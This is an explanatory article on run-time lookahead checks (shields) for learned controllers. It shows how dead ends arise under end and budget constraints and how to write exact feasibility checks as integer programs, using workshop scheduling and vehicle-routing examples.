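# Checking with integer programs that a learned controller's choice leaves a feasible future

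## Learned controllers, hard constraints and integer programs

A lookahead check is a safeguard for a controller that makes a long series of decisions one at a time. Before each decision takes effect, the check solves a mathematical problem called an integer program to find out whether later decisions can still satisfy every rule that will apply to them. If they cannot, the check blocks the decision. The method combines safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to keep learned controllers within limits, with operations research, which has long used integer programs to plan timetables, production and deliveries.

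### Sequential decisions

In a sequential decision problem, the state describes the situation at a given moment, such as where each train stands, how full a tank is, or which jobs are waiting. An action is what the controller does next, and the transition is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. If the outcome is random, the transition is a probability, P(s′ | s, a), that action a in state s leads to state s′. If that probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, the problem is a Markov decision process. An episode is one run from start to finish.

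A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps the current situation to the next action. The controllers considered here are learned, and are often neural networks. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

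Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits the policy to give high probability to the actions the expert took in the recorded situations. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), all variants of behaviour cloning are limited because the training covers the states in the demonstrations but not the unfamiliar states that the policy's own errors lead to. For example, a robot hand that grasps an object slightly off-centre may encounter a view that no demonstration contains. A low error on the recordings therefore does not guarantee success in operation.

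### Why a penalty in training is not enough

The usual way to teach a reinforcement learner a rule is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks the rule. A policy that maximises expected reward will sometimes break the rule anyway, because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

*SARC* (2026), a preprint on governing software agents, compares a safe action that earns 0 with a risky action that earns G with probability 1 − ε and otherwise breaks the rule, at a penalty of M. The expected reward of the risky action is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is above 0 whenever ε < G/(G + M). With G = 1 and M = 99, the best policy takes the risk if violations happen less than once in a hundred tries. Raising M to 999 lowers the threshold to one in a thousand but does not remove it. A designer who knew ε could choose M to suit, so the example proves only that no single finite penalty works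 for every ε, which is all the preprint claims. The example does not apply when outcomes are certain, because a large enough penalty makes an action that is sure to break a rule unattractive to any truly optimal policy.

Trained policies are only approximately optimal, though, and this difficulty remains even when nothing is random. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that a policy trained with a violation penalty is not guaranteed to meet the constraints, especially in situations unlike its training data. It also gives a reason to correct such a policy instead of discarding it. If the penalty is large enough and some feasible policy exists, there are control inputs close to the optimal policy's choices that satisfy the constraints strictly.

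A fixed penalty can also fail to give the right answer purely because of the problem's geometry, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien show in *Position* (2025). Suppose the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, under the constraint sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. The minimum is then at π/2 for any weight c below 1, where sin x is twice the limit, and at 0 for any c above 1, where sin x is far below the limit, so no weight gives π/6. Ramirez and colleagues write about deep learning in general rather than controllers, and they recommend methods that start from the constraint itself, such as one that adjusts the weight during training. They concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may still fail on new data.

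Experimental results are consistent with this. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a slippery grid next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. The agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Some of those slips happened while the agent was still experimenting, and a penalty no larger than the reward is mild, so the result is weak evidence about a finished policy trained with a harsher penalty.

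*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems for safe reinforcement learning, is closer to scheduling. Several algorithms performed differently in training and evaluation. For DDPGLag and SACLag, which learn from stored past experience, the differences could affect the constraints as well as the reward. FOCOPS and CPO, which learn from fresh experience and build the constraint into each update, satisfied the constraints comparatively well. The training method evidently matters, but satisfying the constraints more reliably in evaluation does not guarantee that the next episode will satisfy them.

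### Constraints on a step, on a total and on the end

A per-step constraint applies at every step separately. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the examples of a maximum amount for each dose of a drug and a minimum distance from obstacles. A constraint on a running total limits a sum over the episode, such as fuel burned or hours of overtime. An end constraint applies only to the final state, such as requiring that every order has shipped or that the battery is back at half charge.

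Constraints also differ in how strictly they must hold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. One of the most popular sets a limit on the expected total cost, which individual episodes can exceed. For example, a policy that uses no overtime in half its episodes and 20 hours in the other half meets an average limit of 10 hours. Stricter formulations require the limit to hold with probability 1, in every episode. The hard constraints discussed here are of this stricter kind.

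The most flexible of the seven formulations can express a constraint on the end of an episode, though none is written specifically for that purpose. It requires a cost between 0 and 1 to stay at or below a threshold at each step, and the threshold may change over time. A threshold of 1 forbids nothing, so a threshold that is 1 until the last step and 0 at the last step constrains only the end of the episode.

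End constraints are hard to teach by reward because the signal arrives late. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) describes a penalty on the distance from the required final state that switches on some time before the end, so that the learner gets feedback earlier. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), agents may neglect an end constraint if the reward for meeting it is too small, while too large a reward risks numerical instability and can lead them to neglect their other objectives. A controller also reaches a dead end most easily under end constraints and limits on running totals. A dead end is a state that has broken no rule yet but from which no sequence of actions can satisfy the remaining constraints.

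### Shields

A shield is a component that checks the controller's actions at run time and blocks or replaces any that fail. It does not need access to the controller's inner workings, so its guarantee does not depend on how well the controller was trained.

The usual reference for shielding in reinforcement learning is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017). They adopted the idea from earlier work by Bloem and others, who had proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. However, in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) credit the first shields for reinforcement learning to another 2017 paper, on shield synthesis, by Könighofer and others.

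Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the level could not reach 100 in the next second, but three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring it there, and the controller could not close the valve sooner.

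To compute this shield, they wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events, and combined them with a coarse model of the tank. This produced a game of 602 states between the controller and an environment that makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield permits an action exactly when it leads to a state from which the controller can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. This guarantee holds only relative to the model, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that the shield offers no protection against reaching a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless.

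TempestPy, a Python library that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026, illustrates current practice. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a tolerated level of risk. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the values. It then uses them to restrict the agent through Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. According to Pranger and Könighofer, shielding has so far seen few applications in reinforcement learning research, partly because such tools were lacking, and the library's current method limits it to small state spaces.

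The number of states is a particular obstacle in scheduling. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states. Forty jobs, each either done or not done, already give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, without counting machines or clock times. An integer program can check the one state that the proposed action would produce without a table of all states, but it must be solved again before every action.

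### Integer linear programs

An integer linear program consists of variables, linear constraints on them, and the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. A linear constraint compares a sum of fixed multiples of the variables with a fixed number, as in 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and can't contain a product of variables such as xy. The task is to find whole numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with Ax ≤ b, where each row of the table A and the matching entry of the list b form one constraint. If only some of the variables must be whole numbers, the program is a mixed-integer program.

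Yes-or-no decisions become variables that can only be 0 or 1. If x = 1 means "run the first job now" and y = 1 means "run the second job now", then x + y ≤ 1 prevents running both, and x + y ≥ 1 requires running at least one.

A feasibility question is whether any solution exists. An optimisation problem adds an objective, such as the lowest cost, and its answer is the best solution. The basic lookahead check is a feasibility question because one acceptable future is enough, however poor it may be by other standards.

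Most solvers are based on branch and bound. Suppose three tasks need the same machine, so no two can run together, and a planner wants to run as many as possible at once. The planner maximises x + y + z subject to x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1, where each variable is 1 if its task runs and 0 if not. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called the LP relaxation. Its best solution sets every variable to ½, for a total of 1.5, so no whole-number solution can exceed 1.5. The solver then branches on one variable. With x = 1, both y and z must be 0 and the total is 1. With x = 0, the constraint y + z ≤ 1 again limits the total to 1, so the optimum is 1. In larger problems the solver keeps branching, and abandons a branch as soon as its relaxation has no solution or cannot improve on the best whole-number solution found so far. If the question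 is only whether a feasible solution exists, the search can stop at the first whole-number solution. In the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of variables.

A solver can end such a search in one of three ways. If it returns "feasible", it also gives a solution, which anyone can check by substituting the values into the constraints. If it returns "infeasible", it has closed every branch and no solution exists, but there is no comparably quick way to confirm this by hand. If it reaches the time limit without finding a solution, the question remains open, so the designer has to decide in advance what the controller does in that case.

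Researchers already use integer programs to enforce constraints on learned controllers. *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems* (2023) makes the trained neural network part of a mixed-integer program, so that a solver can impose an energy storage system's operating limits on the controller's actions. The paper claims a theoretical guarantee of zero violations in operation, even on unseen data. Any such guarantee covers only the constraints in the program, so a program that contains only the current step's limits does not ensure that a feasible action will exist at later steps.

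### The workshop example

A workshop has two benches and a working day of three slots. Four jobs, A, B, C and D, must be done by the end of the day, and each takes one bench for one slot. Jobs A, B and C share a single tool, so no two of them can run in the same slot.

| Job | Slots needed | Needs the shared tool | Cannot share a slot with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | B, C |
| B | 1 | yes | A, C |
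| C | 1 | yes | A, B |
| D | 1 | no | – |

The state is the set of unfinished jobs and the number of slots left. An action is the set of jobs to run in the coming slot. The transition is deterministic. It removes those jobs from the set of unfinished jobs and reduces the number of slots left by one. The limit of two benches and the tool conflicts are per-step constraints, and the requirement to finish all four jobs is an end constraint.

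At the start of the day, a complete schedule exists, with A and D in slot 1, B in slot 2 and C in slot 3. The benches have six places, which seems more than enough for four jobs.

Suppose a controller was trained by imitation on days when only one job needed the tool and the order hardly mattered. In slot 1 it proposes to run only D, leaving the second bench empty. This is within the two-bench limit, and D conflicts with no other job. Three jobs would remain, with four bench places across the two remaining slots. May the controller run D alone in slot 1?

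## What has to stay possible: valid choices and dead ends

The controller is not allowed to run D alone in slot 1. Jobs A, B and C would remain for the last two slots, and only one of them can use the tool in each slot. Whatever the controller did next, at least one job would be unfinished at the end of the day. The empty bench places would not help, because the shortage is of time on the tool.

A check of the current slot's rules would accept D alone. Rejecting it takes a definition of what has to stay possible afterwards.

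### Immediately valid and completable

Suppose an episode has T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1. For a state s at step t, let Vₜ(s) be the set of immediately valid actions, meaning those that break no constraint at that step. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s, and let G be the set of final states that satisfy all end constraints.

The definition of a completable state works backwards from the end of the episode:

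- At step T, after the last action, a state is completable if it belongs to G.
- At an earlier step t, a state s is completable if Vₜ(s) contains at least one action a such that f(s, a) is completable at step t + 1.

An action is completable if it is immediately valid and leads to a completable state. Starting in a completable state and choosing only completable actions produces a full sequence aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, a_T₋₁ that meets every remaining constraint. Such a sequence is called a witness plan, and a dead end is a state that has none.

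Limits on running totals fit this definition as long as the state records how much of the limit remains. Two trucks at the same spot, one with 40 litres of fuel and the other with 5, are in different states because they can make different journeys.

*LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for planning routes one stop at a time. For a partly built route, it defines the set of next stops after which the route can still be completed with every constraint satisfied. Like the definition above, this one requires only that a completion exists, whatever its cost.

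### The sixteen choices in slot 1

The four jobs give 2⁴ = 16 possible choices for slot 1.

| Choice in slot 1 | Number | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three of A, B, C, with or without D | 8 | Not immediately valid | The jobs need the same tool |
| Nothing, or D alone | 2 | Immediately valid, but leads to a dead end | Three tool jobs remain for two slots |
| Exactly one of A, B, C, with or without D | 6 | Completable | Two tool jobs remain for two slots, and D fits on a free bench |

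Five of the eight invalid choices also need more than the two benches, but the tool rule already excludes them. A witness plan is easy to find for each of the six completable choices. For example, if the controller runs only A in slot 1, it can run B and D in slot 2 and C in slot 3.

The workshop is simple enough that counting can replace the search for a plan. With n slots left, a state is completable exactly when at most n tool jobs and at most 2n jobs in total remain. Both limits are necessary because a slot has room for only two jobs, of which at most one can be a tool job. They are also sufficient because the controller can give each tool job its own slot and put D on any free bench. The day starts with three tool jobs and three slots, so every slot must include exactly one tool job. Few real problems have a formula this short, so a check usually has to search for a witness plan.

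A one-step check, which tests only whether the next action breaks a rule, would accept both choices that lead to dead ends. Suppose the controller runs D in slot 1 and A in slot 2, both of which are immediately valid. That leaves B and C for slot 3, but running both breaks the tool rule, and running one or neither leaves work unfinished. The one-step check rejects nothing until slot 3, when it has to reject every action.

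### Why some action always passes

A check that covers the whole remaining episode prevents this. Assume the following:

- The model is correct and deterministic, so action a in state s always leads to f(s, a).
- The starting state is completable.
- The check is exact and runs to the end of the episode, so an action passes if and only if it is completable.
- The controller carries out only actions that pass.

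Under these assumptions at least one action passes at every step, and the finished episode satisfies every constraint.

The proof shows by induction that the state is completable at every step. This holds at step 0 by assumption. Suppose the state s at step t is completable, with witness plan aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, a_T₋₁. The first action, aₜ, is immediately valid, and the rest of the plan is a witness plan for f(s, aₜ). Therefore aₜ is completable and passes the check.

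The controller may choose an action b other than aₜ, as long as b passes the check. Then f(s, b) is completable because the check is exact, and it is the state that follows because the model is correct. In both cases the state at step t + 1 is completable, which completes the induction.

At step T, the completable states are those in G, so an episode that ends in one meets its end constraints. It also meets its per-step constraints, because every action the controller took was immediately valid.

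The controller could pick at random among the actions that pass and still satisfy every constraint, though the resulting schedule might be poor. It does not have to follow the solver's plan. Suppose that plan for the workshop is to run A and D first, then B, then C. The controller may still run C alone in slot 1, because running A and D next, followed by B, is a witness plan for what remains.

The assumptions about the start and the model can both fail in practice. If a fourth tool job arrives before the day begins, the starting state is not completable and the check rejects every action in slot 1. This is correct, and it happens early enough for someone to postpone a job. If the tool breaks down for the whole of slot 2, only one slot remains for both B and C, even though the check was correct for the model it used.

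A false acceptance by the check lets the controller into a dead end. A false rejection blocks an action that would have been fine, and a cautious check can make so many of these in one state that the controller has no allowed action left, even though it could have finished from there.

Shields for random environments can also run out of actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that requires a series of h further actions with a sufficiently low chance of a violation. The controller can meet this requirement at one step and later reach a state where no action meets it. The shield then permits the safest available action and any others within a set margin of it. The induction proof does not apply here because the outcomes are random and the check stops after h steps.

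### A route with time windows

In route planning, a dead end can be harder to spot. In *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024) study neural networks that build a route one stop at a time. A single vehicle must visit every stop once. It may arrive before a stop's time window opens and wait, but it may not arrive after the window closes. These networks usually enforce such rules with a mask, which sets the probability of forbidden choices to zero. The usual mask excludes stops that the vehicle has already visited or can no longer reach before their windows close.

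One of their examples has a depot, v0, and four other stops:

| Stop | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| v0 (depot) | 0 | 7 |
| v1 | 1 | 4 |
| v2 | 5 | 7 |
| v3 | 2 | 5 |
| v4 | 4 | 7 |

The vehicle has travelled from v0 to v1 and has to choose among v2, v3 and v4. If it goes to v2, it arrives at time 5, inside that stop's time window, so the usual mask allows the choice. But from v2 it can't reach v3 before time 7, and v3 closes at 5. Going through v4 first would only make it later. No order of the remaining stops works, so v2 is a dead end.

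In this case, a designer could find the problem from the time windows alone. The vehicle cannot serve v2 before time 5 or v3 after time 5, so it must serve v3 first if travel between them takes any time. The designer could add "v3 before v2" as an extra rule, but rules about pairs of stops do not catch every dead end. Three stops may be compatible in pairs but not all together, just as any two of the workshop's tool jobs fit into two slots but all three do not.

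The example shows that choosing v2 leads to a dead end, but not that v3 or v4 would have avoided one. Bi and colleagues also give a smaller example in which a feasible alternative does exist. Its four stops have the time windows 0–7, 1–4, 2–4 and 2–6, and the route v0, v1, v2, v3 satisfies all of them. After v1, the usual mask allows both v2 and v3. Choosing v2 keeps the feasible route open, but choosing v3 makes it impossible to reach v2 in time.

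### When a one-step check is enough

Many routing problems have no dead ends. Suppose a vehicle can carry 10 crates, no customer orders more than 10, and the vehicle may return to the depot to reload as often as necessary. A mask then only has to exclude customers whose orders exceed the load on board. Every state the vehicle can reach has a simple witness plan, which is to return to the depot and serve the remaining customers one at a time, reloading before each. The plan may require a lot of driving, but it breaks no constraint.

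This explains why one-step masks became standard for neural routing. Li and colleagues point out that building a route stop by stop assumes the remaining problem always has a solution, which is true in ordinary routing problems. Time windows also cause less trouble with several vehicles because, as Bi and colleagues note, another vehicle can leave the depot at time 0 and visit the stops the first one missed.

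The argument fails once the number of trips is limited. Suppose two vehicles can each make one trip with up to 10 crates, and the orders are for 6, 6, 4 and 4 crates. If the first vehicle takes both orders of 4, it has room for only 2 more crates, and the second vehicle can take only one of the orders of 6. Each choice respects the capacity limit, but all the orders fit only if each vehicle takes a 6 and a 4.

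Following the depot example, designers can check whether their own problem has a fallback that can finish the episode from every state the controller can reach. If it does, a one-step check is already exact and an integer program would add nothing. In the workshop, unlimited overtime would be such a fallback, but there is none if the closing time is fixed.

### How hard the exact check is

Deciding whether an action is completable can be as hard as solving the whole problem. For one vehicle with time windows, deciding whether any feasible route exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to verify, but no known method solves every case in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

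To see why an exact check inherits this difficulty, imagine a perfect checker that answers immediately. Someone could use it to solve the entire problem:

1. Test the possible actions at the first step until one passes. If none passes, the problem has no solution.
2. Take the action that passed, and test the possible actions at the next step. By the induction proof, one of them must pass.
3. Continue to the end of the episode. The actions taken form a complete solution.

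With T steps and at most m possible actions at each, this procedure calls the checker at most T × m times. For a route with 50 customers, that is at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 calls. If the checker were fast in every case, the procedure would quickly solve an NP-complete problem. Computing an exact mask for such routes is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be verified quickly.

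The argument depends on m being reasonably small. When an action is a set of jobs, as in the workshop, each extra job doubles the number of possible actions. The procedure would then have to choose jobs one at a time within each slot, using a checker that can also check partial choices.

A problem can have dead ends and still be easy to check. Bi and colleagues also consider a ship that collects cargo at a series of ports, each with a limit on how heavily laden the ship may be there. A ship that starts with the deep ports may become too heavy for the shallow ones. If this is the only constraint, a check can sort the remaining ports by increasing limit and test that order, which is quick even for thousands of ports. If any order works, this one does too, because swapping two neighbouring ports in a working order to put the lower limit first never breaks a limit.

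*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capacity-limited routing, where masks are quick to compute and effective, from single-vehicle routing with time windows, where computing an exact mask is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular state may still have a fast answer. The problem also tends to shrink as the episode goes on, since 20 remaining stops can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways and five in only 120.

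A planner that has not yet carried out any of its choices can also escape a dead end by changing an earlier choice. Li and colleagues let their network go back and change an earlier stop when it runs out of options, which works because the vehicle does not leave until the route is complete. A controller that has already sent a train into a section of track or used a machine for an hour cannot undo that decision, so it must check whether a choice leaves a feasible future before acting on it.

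### One-step checks in use

Many safeguards for learned controllers check only one step despite this limitation, partly because longer checks are harder to write down. Probabilistic logic shields, for example, use logical rules to calculate how likely the next action is to be safe. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), these shields can also look several steps ahead if the rules describe future transitions, but specifying those transitions exactly may be cumbersome.

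*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a one-step mask for a spacecraft that moves between inspection viewpoints. The mask allows a move if the planned manoeuvre is within the thrust limit and the remaining fuel. If no move qualifies, the episode ends. Stopping early may be acceptable when visiting each viewpoint is optional. If the spacecraft also had to keep enough fuel to withdraw to a safe distance, the same mask could let it use that fuel to reach one more viewpoint.

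*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a one-step shield on a simulated electricity grid, where the controller can disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step forward and predicts each line's loading, which is the flow through the line divided by its limit. If any loading would be too high, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing.

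In one test, Malik forced a line out of service and ran each controller for 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. One controller was a single learned policy, which Malik tested with and without the shield. The other was a two-level design whose upper level learned to choose from a fixed list of actions. A line is overloaded when its loading is above 1.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per episode |
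|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled the time that the single policy survived, but the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit. These figures do not support Malik's description of the shield as enforcing safety whatever the quality of the policy, because two controllers with a one-step shield had very different outcomes. An exact check on a correct deterministic model would protect both equally.

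It is less clear why the single policy failed. The shield may have accepted actions that left no way to prevent a later overload, or the forced outage may have overloaded lines before the shield could respond. Doing nothing can also be the wrong response. The averages do not distinguish between these explanations. Malik suggests that future work check several steps ahead, particularly because overloads can spread after a delay. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, so its exact figures deserve limited weight.

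*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) rules out dead ends for a simulated hypersonic aircraft before the flight begins. The method divides the combinations of altitude, speed, flight angle and mass into a finite number of cells. It removes every action that breaks a hard constraint or leads to a cell from which the aircraft cannot keep meeting the constraints. Removing an action may leave another cell with no actions, so the calculation repeats until nothing changes. Each remaining cell then has an action that leads to another remaining cell. The induction proof relies on the same property, but here it is established with a table instead of a search. The guarantee applies to the cells, so it extends to the real aircraft only as far as the cells match the aircraft's behavior.

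### Impossible and unlikely

A state can be completable even though the learned controller is unlikely to finish from it by itself.

Suppose the workshop controller has run A and D in slot 1. B and C remain for two slots, so the state is completable. If the controller leaves the tool idle in slot 2 on nine days out of ten, it would finish on at most one day in ten on its own. With the lookahead check, idling in slot 2 is rejected and the controller has to run B or C instead. A shield that acts before every step can therefore test only whether a state is completable, because it can override the controller's later choices when they would prevent completion.

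"Dead end" does not always have this meaning. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot's situation a dead end when one fixed policy has no chance of finishing safely from it, and notes that another controller might still succeed.

The difference matters when a designer tests states by running the controller in simulation. In a correct deterministic model, one successful run proves that the state is completable, since the recorded actions are a witness plan. Failed runs don't prove that a state is not completable, however many there are, because they may all repeat the same mistake. A shield that blocks actions after which the controller usually fails will therefore wrongly reject some valid actions, mostly where the controller is weakest and most needs an alternative.

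*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) gives a formula for what the best possible controller could achieve, in problems where the aim is to stay out of certain failure states. Let l(x) be a number that is positive when state x is acceptable, such as the distance to the nearest failure state. The feasibility of x is then

V(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) },

where u ranges over the possible actions. The maximum selects the best next action, and the minimum records the closest approach to failure along the way. If V(x) is positive, some controller can stay clear of failure from x onwards. Because the formula always takes the best action, V(x) depends on the state and the model but not on the controller in use.

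The size of V(x) also measures how much room for error is left, unlike a yes-or-no check. All six completable choices in slot 1 of the workshop leave two tool jobs for two slots. If the tool is unavailable in either slot, the day's work cannot be finished.

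## Writing the check as an integer program

An exact lookahead check has to find a witness plan or prove that none exists. To write it as an integer program, the designer gives each remaining decision a variable and expresses each remaining rule as one or more linear constraints. The program's solutions should then be exactly the witness plans. The check will accept some dead ends if the designer forgets a rule, and it will reject some completable actions if a constraint is stricter than the real rule.

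### The procedure

1. **List the remaining decisions.** Only decisions that affect a constraint need to appear. Either bench in the workshop can take any job, so the program has to choose slots but not benches.
2. **Create the variables.** In the workshop, xⱼₜ is 1 if job j runs in slot t and 0 if it does not. Quantities such as fuel can be ordinary continuous variables.
3. **Fix the past and the proposed action.** The variables for the current step take the values in the controller's proposal, including the zeros. If the controller proposes D alone, the jobs A, B and C must be 0 in slot 1. Leaving them free would test whether some action that includes D is completable. Running A and D together is completable, so the check would wrongly accept D alone.
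4. **Carry over the state.** The program starts with the fuel that is left, the time since the last inspection and the jobs that are still running. Where a quantity changes over time, an equation links each step to the next. For a battery with charge bₜ, this is bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + cₜ − dₜ, where cₜ is the charge added in step t and dₜ the charge drawn.
5. **Write the constraints** for every remaining step and for the end of the episode.
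6. **Set the objective to zero**, because any feasible plan is enough.

### The workshop program after "D alone"

Four jobs and three slots give 12 variables. For short, let A2 stand for the variable that is 1 if job A runs in slot 2, and so on. The proposal to run D alone in slot 1 fixes D1 = 1 and A1 = B1 = C1 = 0. Job D is then finished, so D2 = D3 = 0. Six variables remain, and the program is to minimise 0 subject to:

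- Each job runs once: A2 + A3 = 1, B2 + B3 = 1, C2 + C3 = 1
- Two benches: A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 2, A3 + B3 + C3 ≤ 2
- One tool in slot 2: A2 + B2 ≤ 1, A2 + C2 ≤ 1, B2 + C2 ≤ 1
- One tool in slot 3: A3 + B3 ≤ 1, A3 + C3 ≤ 1, B3 + C3 ≤ 1
- All six variables are 0 or 1

The integer program has no solution, because two of the three jobs would have to share a slot. The LP relaxation, which allows fractions, does have one. It sets all six variables to ½, so half of each job runs in slot 2 and half in slot 3. The variables for each job add up to 1, each slot uses 1.5 of its two benches, and the variables for each pair of tool jobs add up to 1 in each slot.

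The solver therefore has to branch. If A2 = 1, B and C must both run in slot 3, where they conflict. If A2 = 0, A runs in slot 3, so B and C must both run in slot 2, where they also conflict. Both branches fail, so the program is infeasible and the check correctly rejects D alone.

The designer can avoid this search by replacing the three pairs in each slot with a single constraint:

- One tool in slot 2: A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 1
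- One tool in slot 3: A3 + B3 + C3 ≤ 1

For whole numbers this means the same thing, but setting every variable to ½ now gives 1.5 in each slot, which exceeds the limit of 1. No other fractions work either, because the two tool constraints together limit the sum of the six variables to 2, while the three job constraints together require it to be 3. The relaxation is infeasible, so the solver can reject D alone without branching.

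The two sums also prove infeasibility in a way that anyone can check by hand, which isn't possible for most infeasible results that a solver reaches by branching. Whenever an LP relaxation is infeasible, some weighted combination of its constraints gives a contradiction like this one.

### Strong formulations

Two sets of constraints can have the same whole-number solutions but different LP relaxations. The formulation whose relaxation allows fewer fractional solutions is stronger. If the relaxation is infeasible, no plan exists, but a feasible relaxation is inconclusive unless its solution consists of whole numbers.

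The pairwise version of the workshop has a very weak relaxation. If n ≥ 2 slots remain, the relaxation can spread every job evenly over them, so that each job takes up 1/n of each slot. Any two jobs then take up 2/n of a slot, which is never more than 1. The pairwise constraints therefore hold however many tool jobs there are, and only the bench limit restricts their number. With ten slots left, the relaxation would accept 20 tool jobs even though only ten could have the tool.

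With the single constraint, the relaxation accepts exactly the states that pass the workshop's counting rule, so it always gives the correct answer there.

The stronger constraint follows from the pairs. Adding the three pairs for slot 2 gives 2·A2 + 2·B2 + 2·C2 ≤ 3, and halving this gives A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number in any real plan, so it can be at most 1. The stronger constraint is a cutting plane, which *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) describes as a new inequality that all whole-number solutions satisfy but some fractional ones do not.

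Many solvers detect groups of variables that all conflict with one another and add the stronger constraint for each group automatically. A designer who knows that the jobs share one tool should still write that constraint directly, because the program is then smaller and doesn't rely on the solver finding the group. For 20 tool jobs, one constraint replaces 190 pairwise constraints in each slot.

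### Common constraints in linear form

Most scheduling rules are sums of variables with a limit:

| Rule | Linear form |
|---|---|
| Assignment: job j runs exactly once | Σₜ xⱼₜ = 1 |
| Capacity: the jobs in slot t use at most R units | Σⱼ rⱼxⱼₜ ≤ R |
| Conflict: at most one job from a group runs in slot t | Σ xⱼₜ ≤ 1, over the jobs in the group |
| Budget: the total cost is at most C | Σ cⱼxⱼₜ ≤ C − amount already spent |
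| Quota: at least q jobs of some type run | Σ xⱼₜ ≥ q − number already run, over the jobs of that type |

The last two show how the state enters the program. If the overtime limit is 40 hours and the controller has already used 33, the right side of the budget constraint is 7.

Jobs that take several slots need a variable yⱼₜ that is 1 if job j starts in slot t. A three-slot job occupies a bench in slot t if it started in t, t − 1 or t − 2, so yⱼₜ + yⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + yⱼ,ₜ₋₂ replaces xⱼₜ in the capacity constraint. A job that started before the current step contributes a constant, which reduces the capacity left for other jobs.

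**Precedence.** Suppose job i must run in an earlier slot than job j. One constraint is enough to compare their slot numbers:

Σₜ t·xⱼₜ ≥ Σₜ t·xᵢₜ + 1

A stronger version has one constraint for each slot t, and lets j run by slot t only if i ran before t:

xⱼ₁ + … + xⱼₜ ≤ xᵢ₁ + … + xᵢ,ₜ₋₁

For example, suppose j is in slot 3 and i is split equally between slots 1 and 3. The average slot of i is 2, so the relaxation of the first version allows this. The relaxation of the second version rules it out because only half of i has run before slot 3.

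**If-then rules.** For two yes-or-no decisions, "if x then y" is x ≤ y. "If both x and y, then z" is x + y − 1 ≤ z. A rule that switches a limit on a quantity on or off usually needs a large constant, conventionally called M. For example, "if y = 1, the load must be at most b" becomes

load ≤ b + M(1 − y).

When y is 1, the limit is b. When y is 0, the limit is b + M, which must be high enough to allow any load that could occur. The best value of M is therefore the largest possible load minus b. A smaller M would exclude real plans.

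A much larger M causes different problems. Suppose a furnace produces p tonnes an hour, at most 10, and only when it is on, which the program writes as p ≤ My. To produce 5 tonnes, the relaxation needs y to be at least ½ with M = 10, but only 0.005 with M = 1,000. The furnace can then run while almost none of its crew or start-up cost counts. Rounding makes this worse, because solvers treat a value within a small tolerance of a whole number, often about a millionth, as whole. With M = 10 million, a y of one millionth counts as "off" but still allows 10 tonnes. The solver could then report a valid solution for a dead end, and the check would accept it.

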